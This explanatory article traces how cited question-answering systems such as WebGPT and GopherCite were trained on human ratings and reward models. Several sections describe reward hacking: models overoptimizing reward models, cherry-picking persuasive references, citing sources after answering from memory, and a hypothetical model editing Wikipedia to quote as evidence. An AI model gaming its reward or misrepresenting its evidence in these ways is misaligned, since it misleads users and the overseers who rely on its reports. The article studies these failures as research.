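# From human-rated evidence to automated attribution rewards in cited question answering

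## Cited answers and the judgment of support

Cited question answering is the task of answering a question in free text while citing passages that should support the answer. The system is usually a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, combined with a search step that supplies it with documents. Language models often write fluent sentences that are false, and a cited source lets the reader check them without doing the research again. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, which quotes a source verbatim alongside its claim. Both teams paid people to judge the results, while later systems have mostly used software instead.

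*A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the task formally. Given a question $q$ and a collection of passages $\mathcal{D}$, the system produces statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Each statement $s_i$ has a set of citations $\mathcal{C}_i$, each a passage from $\mathcal{D}$. In practice a statement is usually a sentence, though a citation can also attach to a phrase.

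Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers "1932" and quotes a page that says construction finished in 1932. The citation is the pointer to the page, and the evidence is the quoted sentence. The claim is "the bridge opened in 1932", because "1932" can't be true or false without the question. For this reason, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which set out a standard of support called Attributable to Identified Sources, first defines attribution for standalone propositions and then extends the definition to utterances that depend on context. A judge can easily make a mistake when using the question to complete the answer. If they take "1932" to mean "the builders finished the bridge in 1932", they will accept the quote as support even though they understood the quote correctly.

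A model can learn the format of a cited answer by imitating examples. But as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an objective that rewards likeness to human text does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the wrong synonym. A training method can go beyond imitation by letting the model write its own answers and making the better ones more likely, but this requires a score for every answer. Comparing "1932" with a reference answer would give a score for the date but not for the quote, so a person or an automated system has to judge the evidence.

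### Four questions about one answer

Whether a judge finds a claim supported by the evidence depends partly on how much background knowledge the judge may add. Menick and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any extra information to be convinced. The bridge quote fails by that rule, since a finished bridge can stay closed for months and the page doesn't rule out an opening in 1933. Many readers would still accept the quote because they would assume that bridges open promptly.

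Whether the claim is true is a separate matter. The bridge may well have opened in 1932, even though the model's quote doesn't show it. Or the page might say that the bridge opened in 1932 and be wrong, in which case the evidence supports a false claim. GopherCite produced real cases of this, such as the claim that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with the company's slogan as evidence. Developers still train for support because it is much easier to judge than truth. A rater needs only the page to judge the bridge answer. Nakano and colleagues argue that checking a claim against a set of sources can follow an unambiguous procedure, which improves agreement between raters, while the truth of an arbitrary claim may be technical, subjective or vague.

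An answer must also be relevant to the question. If the model had claimed only that construction finished in 1932, the quote would fully support the claim, but the person asking would still not know when the bridge opened. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite once answered, with a matching quote, that they are the only fruit that does. Such an answer would get full marks if it were scored only on support, and a model can get full marks on support by copying sentences.

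The last question is whether the model relied on the passage, which is called citation faithfulness. The model may have learned the date during its original training, written "1932" from memory, and then attached a page on which the number appears. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Support is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model that takes the date from the page and a model that produces it from memory can give the same answer with the same quote, so readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the output alone. Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to guarantee this kind of faithfulness.

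An experiment on the input can separate them. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, Cohere's model for cited answering, pasted each phrase into a different document, and ran the question again. When the phrase went into a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, the model cited the altered document in 57% of cases; for random documents the figure was 12%. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the missing control, a run with nothing pasted in. They found rates of 9% to 15% on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web pages. The two studies differed in the model, the choice of phrase and the scoring, so the gap between 57% and 15% has no single explanation. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search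 agents that other groups had trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model, and the test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

Pasting tests show that a citation will follow matching words, but not where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests this directly. In the bridge case, its method would change 1932 to, say, 1957 in every retrieved passage and ask again. A model that now answers "1957" used the page, and one that still answers "1932" used its memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory, and all but the two smallest models cited a source for nearly all of these claims. The figures depend on the size of the edit. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date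 was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an entailment classifier, the standard automated check of support, did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that supports its answer. This explanation holds for ordinary use but fits their own experiment less well, because the edit had removed the original date from every passage and the classifier failed to detect the contradiction. Part of the result seems to come from the classifier's weakness with dates.

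### From judgments to a training score

A comparison is a rater's verdict on which of two answers to the same question is better. Suppose that two answers both give 1932, one with the sentence about construction and the other with a sentence saying that the bridge opened to traffic in May 1932. A careful rater prefers the latter. From thousands of such verdicts developers train a reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. In the recipe that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, and that WebGPT took over, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

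$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the question and $r$ the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded verdicts come out as probable as possible. The resulting number has no parts: support, relevance and style all go into it, in whatever proportions the raters' choices imply. It can also contain preferences that people do not share to the same degree. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by shortening them, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%.

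Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling the answering model, or policy, writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy as it was, and each question costs $n$ answers' worth of computation. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward then usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

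$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the model it started from, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a given answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about $2.3\lambda$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still raises the concern behind the second reason when it introduces the penalty, warning that a policy may exploit errors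 in the reward model.

Overoptimization occurs when the score being optimized keeps rising while quality falls. Measuring it with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large reward model and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and found that the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ under best-of-n, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ under reinforcement learning, with constants fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty did not bring a similar improvement and acted like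 stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

Random error is not enough to produce that fall. If the score were quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality were also normally distributed, answers picked for a high score would tend to be worse than their scores suggested, but quality would still rise with the score. A decline requires another kind of error. For instance, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to quotes that contain the same year as the answer, which does no harm until the policy learns to find any page containing that year. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the decline with human judges in 2020, when optimizing far enough against their reward model made its scores anti-correlated with people's preferences. How the effect depends on the amount of rating data is less settled,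 and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it.

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. For example, "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932" entails that the bridge opened in 1932, but "construction finished in 1932" does not. Like support, entailment does not depend on whether the text is correct. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates how likely a text is to entail a statement, so it can judge support automatically when given the evidence as the text and the claim as the statement. A general language model can do the same if instructed to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Counting these judgments over a whole answer gives citation recall, the share of its statements that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of its citations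 that contribute to that support.

With WebGPT and GopherCite, people compared whole answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In most later systems, an automated judge checks claims directly against the cited text, and its verdicts become the reward. In both arrangements a model supplies the score while the policy learns, but the source of that model's standard differs. A reward model learns its standard from raters' verdicts on the kind of answers the policy is learning to write, including their preferences about length and tone. An entailment classifier learns its standard from labelled text pairs, while a prompted judge's standard comes from its general training and the wording of its instructions, so neither requires raters to compare such answers.

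## How WebGPT's raters compared answers with references

OpenAI published WebGPT, its web-browsing version of GPT-3, in December 2021. Most of its questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The answers were a paragraph long and made several claims each, so a rater had to weigh many pieces of support to reach a single judgment.

### Browsing, quoting and answering

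At each step the model received a written description of the browser and replied with a command. Nakano and colleagues show one such description for a question about how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The description contains the question, a passage the model has already quoted from a birdwatching site, a list of its past actions, the visible part of the current page and the number of actions left (96). The model had no other memory of what it had done. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. A reply that matched no command had no effect but still used an action.

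WebGPT collected its references with the Quote command. The model wrote out a passage, and the software searched the current page for it, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If the passage was there, the software stored it with the page's title and domain name. WebGPT therefore could not make up a reference, although it could pick a misleading one.

Browsing ended when the model chose to answer, ran out of actions or reached a limit on the total length of its references. The model then received a new prompt with the question and the stored quotes, but not the pages themselves, and wrote an answer that cited the quotes by number. Because the model and the rater worked from the same short extracts, there was a smaller gap between what the model used and what the rater saw, though post-rationalization was still possible.

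The developers also removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy people's answers from those sites. They hid any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the dataset's reference answer.

GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so the team first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations in which people answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser. They trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All the later work that used ratings started from these models.

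### The seven steps of a comparison

Nakano and colleagues then collected about 21,500 comparisons, at roughly ten minutes each. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered, in which case the comparison ends.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any references the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
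5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on the amount of unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at different levels of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final verdict on overall usefulness.

The ratings in steps 6 and 7 used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For the final verdict, raters could use their own judgment but had a rough order of priorities. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors. Irrelevant information came last, unless there was a great deal of it.

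A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Unlike entailment, this definition allowed a claim to pass without evidence if the rater thought everyone knew it, or to fail despite a perfectly matching quote if the rater distrusted the source. Most later automated judges check only the text, though *SourceBench* (2026) and similar work have begun to automate the rating of sources. *SourceBench* fine-tunes a language model on human labels to score web sources on qualities that include freshness and the authority of the author and domain.

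Suppose two answers to the crow question both advise regular feeding and cite a good source for it, but the second also recommends unsalted peanuts without a citation. A rater who feeds birds at home may treat the peanuts as common knowledge and prefer the second answer because it is more helpful. Another rater may count them as unsupported information, the first priority on the list, and prefer the first answer. Both raters have followed the instructions. When OpenAI announced the system, it wrote that it is difficult to judge which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need support.

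Dunn (2024), an outsider who tried the procedure, ran into the same trouble. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, he called it by far the most in-depth human evaluation procedure he had found, but reported many ambiguous cases and misleading final verdicts. He objected in particular to the allowance for common sense and common knowledge, which vary widely between people, and dropped it from the procedures he designed later. He gives no error rate, so his report shows that the instructions left room for disagreement but not how often paid raters went wrong because of it.

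### What entered training

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the rater's final verdict. They merged "much better" with "better", so ten minutes of reading produced a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie. In training, a tie counted as a 50% chance for each answer. The trustworthiness ratings and the marks on individual claims affected the model only by influencing the rater's final verdict.

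The team also trained the reward model to predict some of the other ratings alongside the final verdict, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out verdicts. One possible reason is that many of the other ratings were missing. For most of the project, raters had to complete every part of the procedure only 10% of the time, and otherwise only the final verdict was compulsory. The test also measured only how well the model predicted overall preferences. Ratings of individual claims might add little to that prediction and still be useful for training a separate score for support, which the team did not report trying.

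The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the remaining 5,500 for evaluation. Each reward model started from an imitation-trained model and scored an answer together with its references. As before, a one-point lead means the answer has a predicted $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The scale has no fixed zero, so a score is only meaningful in comparison with other scores. An answer with an invented detail can score highest in a batch if the others are worse, and its score would not reveal that the detail was invented.

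How much could such a model learn from these verdicts? The researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, where a tie against a definite preference counted as half an agreement. (That the first figure matches the one for a one-point lead is a coincidence.) As a rough guide, ignore ties and assume that every pair has a right verdict, which each rater finds independently with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability

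$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

and 73% agreement implies that $p$ is about 84%. Under these assumptions even a perfect reward model would match an individual rater's verdict only 84% of the time. Real disagreements probably cluster on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong verdict costs less.

The verdicts also came from few people. The team hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and the five most active produced about half of all the data, including demonstrations. The reward model therefore learned largely from a handful of people's judgments about which sources were reliable and which facts were obvious.

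Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while each doubling of its parameters raised it by roughly 0.4%. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the average score of the policy's answers by about 0.13 points, enough to win about 53% of comparisons against a policy trained on half as many.

### Results with people as judges

The main systems used best-of-n, pairing each imitation-trained model with a reward model of the same size. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4 answers per question for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest, because these combinations used compute efficiently. The results below are for the largest, best-of-64 system unless stated otherwise, and ties count as half a preference.

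In the first test, raters compared WebGPT's answers with answers that the human demonstrators had written using the same browser. The raters followed the same procedure as in the training comparisons, with references visible for both answers, and preferred the model's answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not be expected to pass 50%, although Nakano and colleagues concede that it might, by making fewer random slips than people do. The model was about as factually accurate as the demonstrators, so its small advantage in overall usefulness seems to have come mostly from other qualities.

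The second test compared the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to the same questions. Reddit answers rarely cite anything, so the team removed all citations and references from the model's answers. They also hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions and gave them a short version, asking which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more helpful overall. These raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system, published the same year, was preferred 23% of the time over the same kind of answers, though it used much less computing.

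The short instructions told raters to use a search engine to check claims that weren't obvious, which is the independent research that the main procedure avoided. The 69% therefore suggests that training on judgments of support can produce answers that people still prefer when they can't see the support, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. Even without citations, the model's style differed from Reddit's, so raters could often have told the two apart, and some Reddit answers contained links that raters were told not to open. People also go to the forum for original, simplified explanations, which the team had not asked its raters to reward. For these reasons, Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful.

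WebGPT's truthfulness was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written to invite common misconceptions. Human judges rated 75% of its answers as true and 54% as both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Both figures matter because a model can score well on truth by declining to answer. With one prompt, the largest GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. To keep WebGPT's answers short, the team cut them off after 50 tokens (word fragments) and removed any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of the answers empty, and these counted as true but not informative.

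Some of the false answers had references. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and it quoted an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues attributed such cases to the difference between these questions and the ELI5 questions used in training. The raters had judged how trustworthy sources were, but mostly for ordinary questions, for which a search engine tends to return reasonable pages. On ELI5 itself, most of the remaining errors came from paraphrasing or combining information incorrectly. The team did not measure how often these errors occurred, because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

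Browsing and ratings made separate contributions, and a test on trivia questions shows the effect of browsing without ratings. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to extract short answers from the output of the imitation-trained model, without using a reward model. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 69.5% of questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for GPT-3 fine-tuned in the same way without that output.

### Why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning

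Nakano and colleagues optimized against the same reward model using best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's answers 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to that same baseline only 58% of the time. On the reward model's scale, those rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Combining the methods gave little improvement over best-of-n alone. The reinforcement learning model does have the practical advantage of generating one answer per question instead of 64.

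Part of the result may be due to browsing rather than judging. Each of the 64 attempts included its own browsing, so the system could visit many more pages and choose among them with hindsight. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also gives this as a possible reason. Reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour less varied, which hurts when a search may not turn up a good page. Unlike best-of-n, it also needed careful tuning.

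Another explanation is overoptimization. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation-trained and best-of-n systems, so its scores may have been less reliable for the kind of answers that reinforcement learning produced. The distances involved make this plausible. If no two answers have exactly the same score, choosing the best of $n$ shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of

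$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.2 for $n = 64$. The largest model's reinforcement learning run stopped at about 12, nearly four times as far from the imitation-trained model, with less than half the gain. But OpenAI also notes that best-of-n gets more improvement out of a small KL divergence in general, so the distances alone don't prove that the reward model was at fault.

A further clue comes from a second reward model, which Nakano and colleagues trained on separate comparisons to estimate results without paying for new ratings. The original reward model picked the answer and the second one scored it, so errors that only the original model made would bring no benefit. To estimate the result for many values of $n$ from one set of $N$ answers, they sorted the answers by the original model's score, from $S_1$ (lowest) to $S_N$ (highest), and computed

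$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R^{\mathrm{val}}(S_i),$$

where $R^{\mathrm{val}}$ is the second model's score. The fraction is the probability that $S_i$ is the top answer in a random group of $n$, which requires the other $n-1$ to come from the $i-1$ answers below it. This estimate predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. Nakano and colleagues vouch for the second model's scores only where reinforcement learning had not been used, which suggests that the two reward models shared some errors and that reinforcement learning found them. They ran no experiment that separates this explanation from the advantage of extra browsing.

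### What references made easier, and what they rewarded

WebGPT required references mainly to help raters, because it is easier to judge whether sources support an answer than whether the answer is true. Raters therefore agreed more often, which made each comparison more useful for training the reward model. After training, developers can also inspect the full browsing record to see how the model reached an answer. But citations make even a wrong answer look authoritative, so people may rely on it too much.

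The more serious problem is that the model chose the evidence raters used to judge it. Suppose ten good studies have tested whether a supplement improves sleep, and only one found a benefit. An answer that recommends the supplement and quotes this study has a trustworthy source and a supported claim. The rater, who does no research, never learns about the other nine studies. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure therefore gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when they do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. Rating each source for trustworthiness does not solve it, since every source in a one-sided selection can be trustworthy.

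OpenAI said there were already signs of this in WebGPT. Hilton (2022), who had helped to lead the project, wrote in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that optimizing human judgments was showing signs of breaking down with WebGPT. The published evidence is thin and consists mostly of the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. Nakano and colleagues tested this with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each (an affirming one was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?"). Affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and there was no clear sign that the answers took the question's side. All the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models did so more. The experiment covered only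 best-of-n systems, so it cannot show whether the reward model made the tendency worse. Search results may also contribute to the tendency, because a search for why the government faked the landing will turn up pages that assume it did.

In an extreme version, the model would create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia and then quote the edited page as a reliable source, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this if the model ever happened to do it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

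To counter cherry-picking, they suggest debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim and a person then judges. This would show the rater the nine missing studies, but it still depends on a person judging simple claims correctly. Dunn tested that last step by writing false claims designed to fool his own checking procedures. The strictest procedure required several reputable sources from the model and another found by the evaluator. It still accepted the claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition, the supposed paranormal ability to foresee events. The sources that directly or indirectly supported the claim included a reference dictionary, a news article from Canada's public broadcaster, an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry and two books by academics. Dunn counted a source as support whenever someone could reasonably read it that way,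 which made the procedure easier to fool. Even so, the evaluator's extra source did not help, because most of the top search results for "precognition" also supported the claim.

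## How GopherCite's raters judged answers with quotes

GopherCite, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in March 2022, gave raters one short answer and one quote to judge. This was a smaller task than that of WebGPT's raters, who had to reduce a paragraph with several claims to a single verdict. DeepMind built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search instead of browsing the web. It retrieves up to ten pages and writes candidate answers, each based on a long excerpt from one page. A reward model then picks the candidate to show.

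### A program checks the quote, a person checks the support

GopherCite writes the claim first, then the title of a page, then a quote from that page. Each part has its own pair of markers around it, so software can separate the parts. In a reply about the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo", and the quote was a sentence containing "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

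After a short period of imitation training, the model reproduced its quotes perfectly only about 75% of the time, so Menick and colleagues restricted what it could write. The model could choose any token while writing its claim, but once it opened the quote, software blocked every token that would not continue a passage from the pages in the prompt. A similar restriction applied to the title. Because the software was an unfinished prototype, the team also penalized replies with wrong quotes or titles, or with missing parts, during reinforcement learning.

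This check guarantees that the quoted words are on the page, but they may be irrelevant to the claim. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted four lines exactly. The lines describe closed shops, silent streets and a defeat for New Zealand, but they contain no date, which only a person could have noticed.

The order of the parts matters for citation faithfulness. With $c$ for the claim, $e$ for the quote, $x$ for the question and $D$ for the retrieved text, the model's probability of writing a reply is

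$$P(c, e \mid x, D) = P(c \mid x, D)\,P(e \mid c, x, D).$$

The second factor means that the model picks a quote for a claim it has already written. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan suggested to Irving, one of GopherCite's developers, that this trains the model to confabulate convincing evidence. Irving replied that the model at least reads the page before it writes the claim, and that it would take research on models' internal workings to show where the claim really came from. The team had built some of its training examples in the same order. For ELI5 questions, Gopher wrote a claim from a page, and a separate program then searched the page for the most similar text to use as the quote.

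### The two questions and the instructions around them

Raters decided whether each answer was Plausible and whether it was Supported. A plausible answer had to be "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". A supported answer needed enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters marked the answer about the pubs as plausible but unsupported. They marked GopherCite's answer about strawberry seeds, which had a matching quote but explained nothing, as supported but implausible.

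The instructions told raters that the answer came from an untrustworthy model and might be a lie, but that the quote was always genuine and they should assume Wikipedia is always correct. Raters could use only what was on the screen, without looking anything up. The screen showed the page's title but not its address, because the team wanted raters to assess the evidence in isolation.

GopherCite also quoted pages outside Wikipedia. Raters could not see a page's address, so they had only its title and text to tell an encyclopedia from an anonymous web page. WebGPT's raters had scored the trustworthiness of each source, but with GopherCite, source reliability largely dropped out of the judgment while people were still doing the rating. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats whatever the search returns as trustworthy. They rejected a list of approved sites because even Wikipedia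 contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, gives some idea of the consequences. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) extended the method to this conversational model and asked raters the same two questions. They also had people try to make Sparrow break a set of rules. Training reduced violations of most rules, but not of those against giving medical advice and using stereotypes. The team suspected that there was too little training data for these rules, and that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support answers that broke them, partly because the search did not exclude forums.

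After marking both answers, GopherCite's raters chose the one they preferred. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were told to prefer it. Otherwise they could decide for themselves, but were told to favor answers that were helpful, in natural English, and quick to read, for example because the quote was shorter. They could also declare a tie, and they had to justify each choice in at least seven words.

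A choice made under these rules reflects support only when one answer passes both tests and the other does not. Suppose that each answer passes with probability $p$, independently of the other. The share of comparisons that turn on other criteria is then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 50% when half of all answers pass and 68% when 80% do. The real share is probably higher, because two answers to an easy question will tend to pass together. As the policy improves, raters' preferences therefore contain less information about support and more about brevity and style.

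### A reward model with two tasks

The team used raters' judgments in two ways during training. First, it trained the policy to imitate about 5,000 answers that raters had marked as plausible and supported. These came from tens of thousands of candidates written by Gopher, rather than by paid writers, after it was shown a few examples. Second, the team used raters' comparisons to train a reward model with 7 billion parameters. This model was given the question, the claim and the quote without the rest of the page, which was the same material the raters saw.

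The reward model had to predict both the rater's preference and whether each answer was supported and plausible. Its training loss was the average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{supported and plausible}}\big).$$

The preference term depends on a comparison of two answers, as in WebGPT, while the other depends on a judgment of each answer alone. That judgment was a single yes or no covering both plausibility and support. The strawberry answer and the pub answer therefore received the same label, although one failed on plausibility and the other on support.

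Predicting additional ratings had not clearly helped WebGPT's reward model, and Menick and colleagues do not report what their second task contributed. Glaese and colleagues kept this second task for Sparrow and found that it and one other added task improved the prediction of preferences. WebGPT's and Sparrow's results may differ because some of WebGPT's ratings were missing, while Sparrow's raters answered the support question for every response with evidence.

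The reward model learned from 33,242 comparisons, of which 5,817, or 17%, required no new ratings. Menick and colleagues made these from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had labelled altered sentences from Wikipedia as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and marked the relevant passages. For example, a template can turn the FEVER claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator" into the question "Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator?" The two answers, "yes" and "no", cite the same passage, and the preferred answer is "yes" if the annotators labelled the claim as supported and "no" otherwise. To train the reward model to detect irrelevant evidence as well, the team created pairs in which both answers were the same but one had a quote made of random sentences.

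For some comparisons, Gopher rewrote the claim as an open question, such as "Who is Roman Atwood?", and a template supplied the opposing answer by negating the claim. The researchers rated 50 of the finished comparisons themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, a 90% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. Some of the disagreement may come from the open questions. When a claim about someone is marked as refuted in FEVER, the winning answer to "Who is he?" is only a statement of what he is not, which the evidence supports but which is a poor reply.

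The FEVER comparisons were an early, partial step away from collecting new human ratings. People had judged whether evidence supported each sentence, but they did so for a different project, and no answering model had written the sentences. Software converted their labels into preferences. How much this helped is unknown, because the team reports no reward model trained without the FEVER data.

### How often answers passed both tests

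The team tested GopherCite on filtered subsets of ELI5 and Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google Search, paired with answers from Wikipedia. Several raters judged each answer by majority vote, and a tie counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
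|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8 ± 6.7 (n = 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (n = 16) |
| Dataset's own answer and paragraph | 83.5 ± 5.7 | none available |

The best results were 80.0% on Natural Questions and 66.9% on ELI5. The Natural Questions result is close to the 83.5% for answers and paragraphs selected by the dataset's human annotators, so the remaining failures may partly reflect strict raters or awkward questions. The ELI5 result is less certain. The subset included only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which made them more likely to have an answer that a source could support. The team also used the number of candidates that had done best on these same questions, which may have inflated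 the result. When Glaese and colleagues re-evaluated GopherCite with the same questions and procedure, they got 59% ± 7.4. The two intervals overlap, but the true rate may well be below 66.9%.

A control experiment shows that raters responded to the evidence. Menick and colleagues kept the correct answers from Natural Questions and changed only the quotes. With the annotators' paragraph as the quote, 83.5% of answers passed. The rate fell to 51.3% with the sentence from the article whose vocabulary was closest to the question and answer, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 3.5% with a random sentence. If raters had simply approved answers they knew to be right, these rates would have been much closer.

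As with WebGPT, choosing among many candidates helped a lot. On Natural Questions, picking the best of 64 raised the imitation-trained model from 50.4% to 80.0%, and adding reinforcement learning lowered that figure slightly. The team suggests that reinforcement learning made the candidates less varied, and notes that this training used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. On ELI5, reinforcement learning did better at every number of candidates, but the share of its answers that raters found plausible fell as the number of candidates grew. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, since a larger pool gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates.

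People did not necessarily prefer well-supported answers. When Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with GopherCite on ELI5, Sparrow's answers passed both tests 54% of the time, no more often than GopherCite's, but raters preferred Sparrow's 63% of the time (90% interval 56% to 70%). In a separate test, GopherCite's answers won 42.9% ± 7.4 of comparisons with Reddit answers that contained links. These raters saw web addresses and could consider the source's reliability, but their comments suggest that they often chose based on how an answer was organized. The 42.9% isn't comparable with WebGPT's 69% against Reddit answers, because the questions, raters and format all differed.

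### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also used the reward model's score to decide when GopherCite should say "I don't know". The system declined to answer whenever its best candidate scored below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. The reward model's score was a better basis for deciding which questions to decline than the probability the policy assigned to its answer.

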